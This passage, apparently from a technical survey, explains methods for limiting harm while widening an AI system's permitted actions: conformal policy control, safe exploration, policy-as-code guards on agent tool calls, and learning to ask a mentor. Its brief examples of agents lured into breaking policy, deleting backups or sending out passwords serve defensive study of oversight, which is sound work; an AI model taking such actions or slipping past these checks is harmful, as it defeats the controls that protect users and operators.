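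*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead applies pessimism to the reward, fine-tuning the reward model so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar responses. Policies trained on this reward without a KL penalty performed well despite ending up far from the reference policy, and a KL penalty would have excluded them. Distance can therefore overstate or understate the risk of a new policy. It would be more useful to state how much harm is acceptable and work out the permitted distance from that.

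### Setting a limit from measured harm

Conformal risk control does this for a single adjustable setting. Suppose the shop's assistant pays a claim only if its confidence is at least λ. The shop has n past claims with known outcomes, and chooses the lowest λ for which

[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B]/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on claim i at that setting, B is the largest possible loss and α is the risk tolerance. Adding B assumes the worst possible loss on the next claim, whose outcome is still unknown. With 999 past claims, a tolerance of 1% and a loss of 1 for each wrong payment, a setting with nine wrong payments passes and one with ten fails. The expected loss on the next claim is then at most α. This guarantee requires no model of how customers behave, but the past claims and the next one must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

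The original guarantee also requires that raising λ never increases a loss. The loss from a wrong payment meets this requirement because a stricter threshold can only prevent the payment, but the share of payments that are wrong does not. If a batch contains ten payments, one of them wrong, and a stricter threshold removes five of the correct ones, the share rises from 10% to 20%.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, separates the original proof into two parts. First, a loss that can only fall as the setting becomes stricter makes the procedure stable, roughly meaning that no single record has much influence on the chosen setting. Second, stability gives the guarantee, so other stable procedures can be used instead. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a bound, for any bounded loss, on how far the risk can exceed the tolerance.

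Prinster and colleagues change the direction of the search. Their generalized version starts at the safest setting, moves towards more aggressive ones and stops before the first one that fails, so it never reaches later settings whose estimated loss is low only by chance. The expected loss is at most α + Kε, where K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the setting, and ε is the average change in the chosen setting when one record replaces another.

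### Conformal policy control

This still doesn't tell the shop which policy to run, because whether a refund is wrong does not depend on any setting. Prinster and colleagues therefore make the policy itself adjustable. The shop first runs the baseline and records each request, the action and any harm. It uses some of these records to train a candidate by whatever method it likes, and keeps the rest for calibration. It then combines the two policies by capping the likelihood ratio at β:

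capped policy ∝ min(candidate probability, β × baseline probability).

The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1 in each situation. A very low cap gives the baseline, and a very high cap gives the candidate.

Suppose the assistant can escalate a request to a clerk, make a small refund or make a large one. Escalating does no harm, while 1% of small refunds and 20% of large refunds are wrong. The baseline takes the three actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the candidate with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. At a cap of 5, we take the smaller of the candidate's probability and five times the baseline's, which is 0.2 for escalating, 0.45 for a small refund and 0.05 for a large one. These add up to 0.70, so dividing each by 0.70 gives the capped policy.

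| Policy | Escalate | Small refund | Large refund | Risk of a wrong refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.29% |
| Cap of 1 | 0.667 | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0.97% |
| Cap of 5 | 0.286 | 0.643 | 0.071 | 2.1% |
| Candidate | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 4.6% |

The shop doesn't know the true risks in the last column and has to estimate them by reweighting the baseline's records. The weight w of each record is the likelihood ratio between the capped policy and the baseline. The estimate is

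[Σ(wᵢ × lossᵢ) + w_max × B]/(Σwᵢ + w_max).

The term with w_max is a reserve for the next request, calculated as if that request had the largest possible weight and the worst possible outcome.

Suppose the shop has a tolerance of 1% and 10,000 calibration records, with 9 wrong small refunds and 20 wrong large ones, matching the true rates exactly. At a cap of 1, each refund has a weight of 3.33, so the 29 wrong refunds contribute 96.7 and the reserve adds 3.3. The total of 100, divided by 10,003.3, is just under 1%, so the cap passes. At a cap of 1.05, the estimate is 1.03%, so the search stops and the shop uses the cap of 1. Without the reserve, 1.05 would have passed too. With only 1,000 records in the same proportions, the reserve would count for ten times as much, and the highest passing cap would be about 0.69.

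The fixed direction of the search also matters here. If the shop estimated the risk of many policies and picked the most aggressive one that looked safe, it would tend to pick one that looked safer in the records than it was. Conformal policy control makes the choice part of the calibrated procedure, so the guarantee covers the policy the search selects.

To run the capped policy, the shop can use rejection sampling. The candidate proposes an action, and a program accepts it with probability

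min(1, β × baseline probability/candidate probability).

If the program rejects the proposal, the candidate makes another, and nothing happens to the customer until a proposal passes. At a cap of 1, the program always accepts an escalation but accepts only 15% of small refunds and 5% of large ones. Overall it accepts 30% of proposals, so a decision takes 3.3 proposals on average. Drawing proposals from the baseline can be more efficient at low caps. The shop can change its tolerance later without retraining either policy, but it has to calibrate a new cap.

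Rescaling can push the final likelihood ratio above the cap. At a cap of 5, both kinds of refund are 7.1 times as likely as under the baseline, and the capped policy makes small refunds more often than even the candidate would. The effect can be much larger in the example of the rare phrase. If the candidate pays 99% of the time when the phrase appears, a cap of 5 reduces this to 0.05%. But if the candidate pays 99.9999% of the time, it gives all other actions so little probability that the capped policy still pays 83% of the time after rescaling.

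The reserve would prevent this if the largest weight were known. Such a payment has a weight of more than 800,000, which would make the estimated risk enormous and force the whole assistant back almost to the baseline. But Prinster and colleagues estimate the largest weight from a sample of the candidate's outputs. A sample of 1,000 e-mails has only about a 10% chance of containing a phrase that occurs once in 10,000, so the estimate could miss the problem.

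### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.6 of the paper bounds the expected loss of the selected policy:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here ε is the average relative change in the selected cap when one calibration record replaces another. With a tolerance of 1% and a maximum loss of 1, an ε of 0.1% gives a bound of about 1.1%, and an ε of 1% gives about 2%. In the refund example, replacing an escalation with one more wrong refund would lower the highest passing cap from 1.00 to 0.95. Most replacements would change the cap far less, because few records involve harm.

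The proof also requires the policy to change smoothly with the cap, and the way the cap works ensures this. Raising the cap by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%. The generalized risk-control method instead has to assume that the losses change smoothly, which depends on the outside world and is harder to check.

The theorem applies to exact weights. After several rounds, these depend on every order in which the successive policies could have produced the data, which is too much to compute. Prinster and colleagues therefore approximate the earlier policies as a single mixture. The approximation makes no difference for the first expansion, when all the records come from one baseline, but the proof does not cover it in later rounds.

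### The experiments

One of the four experiments tests only the generalized risk-control method. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 4,851 medical questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims. The method then set a confidence threshold for keeping a claim, and the loss was the share of kept claims that were false. The policy that wrote the answers never changed. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average loss stayed at or below the target for targets from 0.5% to 10%. The method kept at least as many true claims as two older methods, and often many more. GPT-3.5 Turbo also labeled the claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers, so the result depends on the accuracy of its labels.

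Another experiment tested policy control in active learning, where a system chooses which data points to learn from. The data sets covered robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. Prinster and colleagues marked unusual records as likely to be "infeasible". Without policy control, the system tended to choose these records because its predictions for them were uncertain. Each run started with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration, and added ten more one at a time. With a tolerance of 20%, policy control kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target while the prediction error fell, in some cases below the error without control.

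The test closest to a language-model application was sequence design. A model with 14 million parameters proposed strings of 32 symbols. An artificial scoring function rewarded certain patterns and rejected as invalid any string with a forbidden pair of neighboring symbols. This imitates the search for useful proteins, in which a laboratory cannot produce many of the candidates. The baseline had learned from about 100,000 scored strings, and 20 rounds of preference training followed to improve on it. The share of invalid strings quickly rose above 80% without policy control. When policy control was added, the share followed the chosen tolerance and the scores still improved. At tolerances above 60%, the controlled model slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one.

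In the last experiment, the task was to find the highest point of a two-dimensional function while avoiding a forbidden region. With a tolerance of 40%, policy control kept the violation rate well below that limit at all three settings of the search method. Without control, the same search exceeded 40% at every setting, and its reward was about the same or slightly lower.

Prinster and colleagues suggest that moderate limits improved results because the system wasted fewer attempts on infeasible options. That benefit depends on harmful actions also being unproductive. An invalid protein is useless to the designer, but a wrongly approved refund still saves the clerk's time, so limiting wrong refunds could reduce the time saved. The policy-control tests also used very loose tolerances. The method held failure rates near 20%, 40% or 60% in simulations where failures were harmless, but a shop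 that accepts one wrong payment in a hundred requests would need it to work at much lower rates.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The baseline must already be within the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues point out that any existing policy qualifies if its risk is acceptable, and that an operator who knows little can set a loose tolerance. A looser tolerance gives a weaker guarantee. The operator can use the records to confirm that the baseline passes, but only if there are enough of them. With 99 records, a tolerance of 1% and a maximum loss of 1, the reserve alone uses up the whole tolerance, even if none of the records shows any harm.

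Like SPIBB, the method cannot start from the shop's first-day assistant, because any multiple of a zero probability is still zero. The new policy can take an action that the baseline takes very rarely, but the action's estimated harm is then based on only a few records.

The method also corrects only for the change of policy, not for customers changing their requests once they learn the new rules. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating when they occur, or accepting some excess risk. Recalibration happens after at least some of the new requests have arrived.

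An upper bound on the loss is easy to justify when the worst outcome is one wrong refund. If the shop measures loss in dollars, allows refunds of up to $500 and tolerates an average loss of $1 per request, it needs at least 499 harmless records before even the baseline passes. The reserve requires more records when the worst possible loss is larger. An irreversible disaster may have no meaningful upper bound.

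The likelihood ratio is easy to compute for three refund actions. For a language model's complete response, the ratios of the individual tokens multiply, as they do for long recorded sequences. If the candidate gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than the baseline does, the ratio for the whole response is almost 14,000. With a cap of 5, rejection sampling would accept such a response less than once in 2,700 attempts. The sequence-design test used strings of only 32 symbols, so it does not show how well the method works for long conversations. If the baseline is a group of clerks, their probabilities have to be estimated, and errors in those estimates also undermine the guarantee.

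The guarantee is an average over requests and over possible sets of calibration data. The assistant could be wrong on 10% of requests in a category that makes up a tenth of the total, make no mistakes elsewhere and still meet a 1% tolerance. An unlucky set of calibration records could also produce a cap that is too high. The high-confidence test that Chittepu and colleagues used instead guarantees that the procedure will rarely return a policy whose average harm exceeds the limit. Like conformal policy control, it guarantees nothing about an individual request. The test can only accept or reject a finished candidate, while conformal policy control can make an unsafe candidate usable by holding it closer to the baseline.

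## Growing the set of actions known to be safe

Conformal policy control limits the average rate of harm, and it cannot add an action that the baseline never takes. Safe exploration, a family of methods from statistics and robotics, can add new actions, but it is stricter about harm because every action the system tries must be safe with high probability. The system may try something new if it is similar enough to what it has already tested. The permitted set, meaning the actions the system may currently take on its own, starts small and grows as test results come in.

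The approach suits problems where a single bad trial does damage. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) wanted to find the best electrical stimulation for patients recovering from spinal cord injuries. A doctor can choose among many electrode settings but can't test them freely, because some cause pain or harm. Since similar settings tend to have similar effects, the doctor can start with settings known to be safe and gradually try others close to them.

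### How SafeOpt chooses what to test

The SafeOpt algorithm starts from a safe seed, a set of one or more options that people already know to be safe. Each option x has an unknown value f(x) and is safe if this value is at least a threshold h. Testing an option gives its value plus random noise. A statistical model, a Gaussian process, uses the tests so far to estimate the value of every option, including untested ones. The error bars on these estimates are narrow near tested options and wide far from them.

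SafeOpt also needs a limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the value can change. Two options a distance d apart may differ in value by at most L × d. If l(x) is the lower end of the error bar for a permitted option x, SafeOpt adds a new option x′ to the permitted set when

l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

x′ must be safe even if the value at x is at the bottom of its error bar and falls as fast as possible from x to x′.

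Many safe tests would not enlarge the set, so SafeOpt looks for "expanders", permitted options where a good result could add a new option to the set. It finds them by repeating the calculation with the upper end of the error bar. It also tracks the permitted options that could still be the best. In each round, it tests the option from these two groups with the widest error bar.

The expanders matter because options at the edge of the set often look mediocre. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tests the permitted option whose error bar reaches highest. On artificial functions, the simpler method sometimes skipped mediocre options at the edge and so never found the better ones beyond it.

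Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded data. In one test, it recommended movies, and a recommendation was safe if the user had rated the movie at or above the average of all ratings. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all safe, while a search without safety limits made an unsafe one on its fourth try. Across users, SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe recommendation. The results were similar for 351 recorded stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. In both tests, they had first fitted the model to data of the same kind, an advantage a system in unfamiliar surroundings would not have.

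### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a machine has a single dial, and its safety can change by at most 2 per unit of the dial. A setting's margin is the amount by which its safety exceeds the required threshold, so any setting with a margin of at least 0 is safe. If we ignore noise for now and the margin at position 0 is 1, every setting up to 0.5 is safe, because the margin can fall by at most 1 over that distance. The operator then moves to 0.5 and measures again.

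| Position tested | Margin measured there | Size of next step | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The steps get smaller as the margin shrinks. If the margin keeps falling at the same rate as between 0.5 and 0.8, it reaches zero at 0.95. Each further step then covers two thirds of the remaining distance, so the operator gets closer to 0.95 but never passes it.

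Suppose the settings between 0.95 and 1.2 are unsafe, and a safe region with much better results begins at 1.2. The operator can never certify that region from below the gap. A margin large enough to certify one setting also certifies every nearer setting in the same direction, so a certificate that reached 1.2 would also have to cover the unsafe settings. A second dial might allow a safe way around the gap.

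Noise stops the expansion earlier. If the operator can learn each margin only to within 0.1, the last useful measurement is at 0.875, just before the margin falls to 0.1. Assuming too low a limit on the rate of change is more dangerous. If safety can actually change by 4 per unit, the margin of 1 at position 0 guarantees safety only up to 0.25, and the setting the operator tries next, at 0.5, could be one unit below the threshold.

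### The largest reachable safe set

Sui and colleagues define the limit of this process exactly. Let S be a set of safe options whose values the operator knows to within ε. One step of expansion adds every option x′ for which some x in S satisfies

f(x) − ε − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

Repeating this step from the safe seed until it adds nothing new gives the largest reachable safe set. For the dial, this set ends at 0.95 with perfect measurements and at 0.875 with measurements accurate to 0.1.

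This set formally defines how far stepwise expansion can go. It depends on the seed, the accuracy of the measurements and the assumed limit on change. A better algorithm can certify the actions in this set faster, but it cannot certify any outside it without further assumptions. An operator who started at 1.3 on the dial would have a different reachable set with better options. The choice of the first trusted system can therefore determine which useful systems the operator can ever reach.

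SafeOpt's main theorem shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never tests an unsafe option and, after a finite number of tests, finds an option within ε of the best one in the reachable set. Halving ε requires at least four times as many tests. The failure probability δ covers the whole run, so the risk does not accumulate with each step as it does in a chain of separate approvals.

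The price is very wide error bars. They extend √β standard deviations on each side of the estimate, and the theorem uses

β = 2B + 300γ × ln³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the current round, B limits how irregular the function can be, and γ measures how much t tests could reveal about it. With δ at 5% and γ at 1, the error bars would extend about 90 standard deviations in the very first round. With such wide bars, the permitted set would hardly grow.

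### Getting there and getting back

SafeOpt can jump from any permitted option to any other, but a robot has to pass through the states in between. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts the method to this case. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, lets a robot enter a new state only if the state is above the safety threshold, the robot can reach it through safe states, and the robot can return from it to the previous safe set through safe states.

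The return condition is necessary because a series of safe moves can leave a robot stuck. A Mars rover that can safely drive down a steep slope may be unable to climb back up. At the bottom of a crater, the rover has broken no rule and suffered no damage, but it can neither explore further nor go home. If a robot can always return, choosing the wrong direction only wastes time.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation based on real Martian terrain, a 120-by-70-meter area with a crater and a hill too steep to climb. The rover knew how its moves would change its position but not the height of the ground. Slopes steeper than 30 degrees could damage it, so the algorithm used a stricter limit of 25 degrees. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. A version without the return condition soon got stuck, and a version without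 the slope limit drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. A version that didn't look for expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

SafeMDP has a theorem like SafeOpt's, but this test did not use the error bars the theorem requires. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which gives error bars of about 1.4 standard deviations. If the model is right, the true value lies below the bottom of such a bar about 8% of the time. They chose this value to show that the method can be safe in practice with less caution, and the stricter slope limit gave some extra protection. The success is therefore evidence about only one map and one tuned model, and it does not confirm the theorem's guarantee for the whole run.

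### What later methods add

Exploration lowers performance even when nothing goes wrong. In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) split the process into two phases. The system first tries random actions from the safe seed until the certified set is likely to contain the best action, and only then starts to optimize. Their bound on the performance lost during the first phase grows in proportion to that phase's length, and the operator bears this loss before seeing any benefit from the expansion.

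Another practical difficulty is that operators rarely know the limit on the rate of change. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) do without this limit and certify an option when the lower end of its error bar is above the threshold. They choose the test that should reveal most about whether some uncertain option is safe, or about the value of the best permitted option. They therefore define the largest reachable safe set differently. Each step adds the options that every valid model would certify. A model is valid if its error bars contain the truth and are narrower than ε throughout the current set.

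On 50 random two-dimensional functions, the method from Bottero and colleagues did about as well as SafeOpt, and a search without safety limits broke the constraint hundreds of times as often as either. The new method's advantage over SafeOpt appeared on a one-dimensional function where the best safe option lay beyond a stretch that was only just safe. The new method measured that stretch closely and got through it, while SafeOpt took longer when its rate limit was too high or too low. The new method still assumes that the model describes the function correctly. Bottero and colleagues also acknowledge that users normally replace the theoretical width of the error bars with a constant, because the theory requires a quantity that is hard to estimate.

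SafeMDP divides the world into a grid, which is impractical for a car whose position, speed and direction vary continuously. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) removes the grid but keeps the return condition. It proves a finite limit on the number of measurements, and this limit doesn't depend on how finely one divides the space. The system can measure at any safe place that is uncertain enough, instead of driving across the whole area to the most uncertain one. It can also explore only as much as it needs to reach a goal. The researchers tested the method on simulated vehicles. Their theory assumes that the operator knows exactly how the vehicle responds to its controls.

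Real robots can skid, so Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, allow for moves with uncertain results. In their method, a place is returnable only if the robot has an action there that is certain to keep it in the safe area and has some chance of bringing it closer to home. Every place where that action might leave the robot must meet the same condition. The robot may enter new territory only if every place it might land is safe and returnable. They tested the method on eight simulated maps and in a tabletop task where a robot arm had to push past unfamiliar bottles without tipping them over.

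The version for continuous spaces drops the return condition, so the robot should stay safe at each moment but may get stuck. If it can't find a way forward, it may also shrink its error bars by 1% at a time, down to a set minimum, until more places count as safe. Shinde and colleagues present this as a choice between safety and finishing the task. It also means the system accepts weaker evidence of safety where it has too little to proceed.

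### Why software agents need a different kind of boundary

All these methods assume that nearby actions are about equally safe. But there is no agreed way to measure how close two customer e-mails or two of an AI agent's commands are to each other. A command that deletes a folder of temporary files may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes the user's encryption keys.

The movie test suggests a partial solution. Sui and colleagues used other people's ratings to learn which movies were similar, and the shop could likewise use past cases to learn which refund claims are similar. But it would still need a reliable model of how risk changes with similarity. It would also face a problem the movie test didn't have, because fraudsters would deliberately write claims that resemble safe ones.

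Some of the method carries over to software. The shop's first-day assistant is a safe seed, and the return condition still makes sense. An agent can undo its edits to a document if an earlier version is saved, so deleting the backups would violate the condition even if it did no immediate harm. Instead of using distances, developers describe the permitted set with rules about which actions the agent may take.

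### Turning written policies into rules

Organizations usually write their rules in ordinary prose, which a program can't enforce directly. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate them into Cedar, a language for access permissions. The model drafts the rules from the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the written policy. A conventional program rejects drafts with faulty syntax, references to things that don't exist, contradictions or rules that have no effect, and another language model checks whether the draft matches the meaning of the original. Once the rules pass, a separate program checks every tool call against them and blocks the call if the check itself fails. This program is not a language model, so it can't be persuaded to ignore a rule.

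Mondl and colleagues tested their rules on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in which agents work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used an artificial one with 88 rules. Other researchers had written this policy with the help of a language model and programmed 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues translated the policy automatically, added some technical restrictions from the earlier hand-written software, and replayed recorded agent runs to see which ones their rules would have stopped.

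On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs that tried to write data, depending on which tools the agent had. On tasks designed to lure the agent into breaking the policy, they blocked every run that tried to write. The totals reported by Mondl and colleagues imply that the rules also blocked runs without a write, although the paper says this could not happen. With one set of tools, the rules blocked 173 ordinary runs, and only 79 of these had tried to write.

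Mondl and colleagues take the high numbers as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written ones did. They measured coverage but not how much useful work the agents could still do. The two rules that blocked the most actions require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before it writes anything. A live agent might do both after a first refusal and then finish its task, but a replay of old runs can't show whether it would. Judging by the replay alone, the set of permitted actions is close to that of the shop's first-day assistant.

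The guarantee covers only the last stage of this process, in which the checking program applies the Cedar rules exactly. The evidence that these rules match the written policy is a language model's judgment, and the policy itself may omit a danger. Cedar also does not store earlier requests. It evaluates each request using whatever context the surrounding software supplies, and Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of actions to future work.

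### Revising the rules from experience

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) automatically adds exceptions to rules that are too strict and extends rules that miss dangers. It starts with rules written by experts and a collection of agent runs that people have labeled safe or unsafe. In everyday use, the labels could come from users who approve or reject an agent's proposed actions.

The rules combine yes-or-no properties of an action, such as whether it deletes files or contacts an outside computer. AutoSpec finds the runs that the current rules misclassify, and a logic program searches for the smallest combination of properties that separates the missed dangers from the false alarms. AutoSpec then tries several edits and keeps the best one if it improves the overall score. For example, a rule might block every network connection, including those of harmless programs that install software.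 AutoSpec would add an exception for these programs, which enlarges the permitted set. If the rules then failed to block a script that read passwords and sent them to an outside computer, AutoSpec would add a rule against that combination, which shrinks the set.

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 runs of agents that execute code and 100 runs of simulated household robots. They scored the rules using F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe runs that the rules catch. A perfect score is 1.

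| Rules | False alarms | Unsafe runs missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, expert rules | 31 | 1 | 0.698 |
| Code, after revision | 2 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Robots, expert rules | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| Robots, after revision | 4 | 3 | 0.933 |

The code results come from runs that AutoSpec did not use to revise the rules. The robot results seem to include runs that it did use, since they count all 52 unsafe runs in the data. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues revised the rules using 70% of the runs and tried them on the rest. The revised rules missed about one in twelve unsafe code runs and one in nine unsafe robot runs. These results are good for rules that people can read and correct, but the rules miss too many unsafe runs to be the only safeguard.

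AutoSpec uses the properties to judge which actions are similar, as SafeOpt uses distance. An exception for temporary files therefore treats all of them as equally safe to delete, including one that another program is still using. SafeOpt adds an option only when the worst plausible case is still safe, whereas AutoSpec adds an exception when the F1 score on past runs goes up. F1 gives a missed danger no more weight than a false alarm. For example, an edit to the expert rules for code that removed 20 false alarms but let one more unsafe run through would raise F1 from 0.70 to 0.85, however much damage that run did. Ma and colleagues guarantee that the score never falls on the runs used for revision, but they don't bound future harm or claim that the final rules are the best possible.

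AutoSpec also needs examples of unsafe behavior. When a person rejects a proposed action, they supply an example before the action is carried out. But if the rules allow an action without human review, people can label it unsafe only after it has happened. Developers can collect some examples in a sealed test environment, as was done for the code benchmark.

Like the Cedar rules, AutoSpec's rules apply to one event at a time. Reading a password file and contacting an outside computer may each be routine, but doing the first and then the second can be theft. Developers can write properties that take earlier actions into account, such as "has read a password file in this session", but they have to think of each dangerous combination first. With 30 permitted actions, there are 870 possible sequences of two different actions and 24,360 of three. SafeMDP avoids listing dangerous sequences by requiring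 a safe way back from every state, but checking this requires knowing where each action leads.

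## Handing doubtful cases back to something trusted

An AI system that cannot predict what an action will lead to can leave the decision to someone who can. The shop's first-day assistant does this with every request. To expand what it may do, the shop has to decide which requests the assistant may handle itself.

When in doubt, the system can ask a mentor, meaning a trusted person or system, what to do. Alternatively, a simple trusted program can take over from a complex one before the situation gets out of control. Learning theorists have mostly studied mentors, while engineers have been building such backup controllers since the 1990s.

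### Chances that multiply

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models a system that can make irreparable mistakes. In each round, the system sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole task is the product of these chances, so a risk that seems negligible in one round can become large when repeated over many.

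| Chance of avoiding catastrophe per round | Over 1,000 rounds | Over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | 99% | 90% |

Most learning theory evaluates learners by their average error. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds has an error rate of 0.1%, and by the usual standard it succeeds if that rate keeps falling as tasks get longer. But if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, this learner has only about one chance in 23,000 of avoiding one.

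Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through the whole task minus the system's. They want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the system asks for help to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows. A small regret gives little assurance of safety if the mentor is reckless. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

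The system never observes the chances themselves. A day when nothing goes wrong doesn't show how close it came to disaster, so the system learns only from the mentor's answers. It can therefore start from the inactive first-day assistant and ask about everything, because each answer from a clerk shows how to handle a claim. SPIBB and conformal policy control cannot start from that assistant.

### Why occasional questions are not enough

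To use an answer more than once, the system has to apply it to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption behind this local generalization. If x is the present situation and x′ is one the mentor has already dealt with, then

|chance with the mentor's action for x − chance with the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where both chances refer to acting in x. If a clerk has paid a claim, then paying a nearly identical one is almost as safe as whatever the clerk would do with it.

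Even with this assumption, an algorithm that asks in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In the proof, each situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into many short sections. There are two possible actions. In each section, one is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. The risk of the risky action is zero at the edges of a section and highest in the middle.

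Suppose the task has a million rounds and the line has 10,000 sections. With L at 1, the wrong action carries a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average and 1 in 20,000 at most. A system that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. It guesses wrong in about half of them, so it makes about 450,000 risky choices. Its chance of getting through the task is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have succeeded.

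With 10,000 questions, the system could have learned the right action everywhere, but a different environment could have more sections. The proof uses many more sections than questions, but far fewer sections than rounds. With as many sections as rounds, the construction would fail because local generalization would make the wrong action nearly harmless. Even a system that was wrong every time would then have at least a 61% chance of getting through.

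### Learning the mentor's rule

In this construction, the mentor's decisions follow no pattern. The positive result instead assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. Suppose the clerks pay claims below some cutoff and refuse the rest, but the assistant doesn't know the cutoff. A single claim of $30 could be paid or refused, depending on the cutoff. But no cutoff allows the smaller of two claims, such as $20 and $50, to be refused and the larger to be paid, so the VC dimension of the class is 1.

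A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are spread out, meaning that no group of them is more than a fixed number of times as likely as in a uniform draw. If an opponent can choose each situation exactly, the proof needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement. The rule about amounts doesn't meet it when amounts can vary continuously, because the opponent can always pick one between the highest amount the clerks are known to pay and the lowest they are known to refuse.

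The algorithm gives a weight to each policy in the class, or in a smaller set that approximates it. In each round, it draws a policy at random according to these weights. If the mentor has never chosen the action this policy proposes in a sufficiently similar situation, the algorithm asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it usually takes the proposed action. It also asks the mentor in a few randomly chosen rounds and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

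The proof limits the number of mistakes and the harm from each mistake separately. The random questions limit the number, because they shift weight towards policies that agree with the mentor. The similarity test limits the harm, because a mistaken action is still one that the mentor chose in a situation within some distance ε of the present one. Each mistake therefore adds a risk of at most L × ε.

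We still need to show that the similarity test does not trigger too many questions. Each answer makes a small neighborhood familiar, and a limited space has room for only so many neighborhoods. But an answer makes the neighborhood familiar only for the action the mentor chose, which makes the questions harder to count. These neighborhoods make up the system's permitted set, which grows each time the mentor handles a new kind of case.

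The system needs local generalization as well as a mentor whose behavior it can learn. Without local generalization, any single mistake could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid all mistakes while asking the mentor for help less and less often.

### Decisions that change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the system and the mentor on the same series of situations. In most real tasks, a bad decision also leads to worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to this case, with no resets and no guarantee that the system can return to an earlier situation.

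Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the system can't tell in advance which is which. Some earlier theories compare a system only with the best it could still do from its present position. By that standard, a system in Hell does perfectly well, because no action there can change its reward. They instead compare it with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point, so a system that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has almost the largest possible regret.

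They prove that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier model also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The proof treats catastrophe as being led into some set of bad situations. Because the algorithm never observes the chances of catastrophe, its guarantee covers every such set at once, so it must end up in much the same situations as the mentor. The total reward lost over T rounds is then at most T + 1 times the algorithm's bound on the total risk. If that bound shrinks as T grows, the average loss per round goes to zero.

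The 2025 paper guarantees fewer questions than the 2024 one, but its bound on the total added risk shrinks more slowly as tasks get longer. For example, with a mentor of VC dimension 1, situations described by a single number, L set to 1 and the constants in the bounds left out, the system makes about 330 mistakes over a million rounds. Each adds a risk of at most one in a thousand, for a total of 0.33. Over a trillion rounds, it makes about 21,000 mistakes, but each adds at most one in a million, for a total of 0.02. The total falls with the number of rounds planned, not during a particular run, because an operator who plans for more rounds sets a stricter test of similarity from the start.

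The number of questions depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constants again, the bound on the share of rounds with a question is as follows.

| Numbers describing a situation | 1 million rounds | 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

Describing a customer's e-mail would take many more than ten numbers, so with only the theorem's guarantee, the shop's assistant could keep asking about almost everything for years. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of past decisions could reduce the number of questions considerably.

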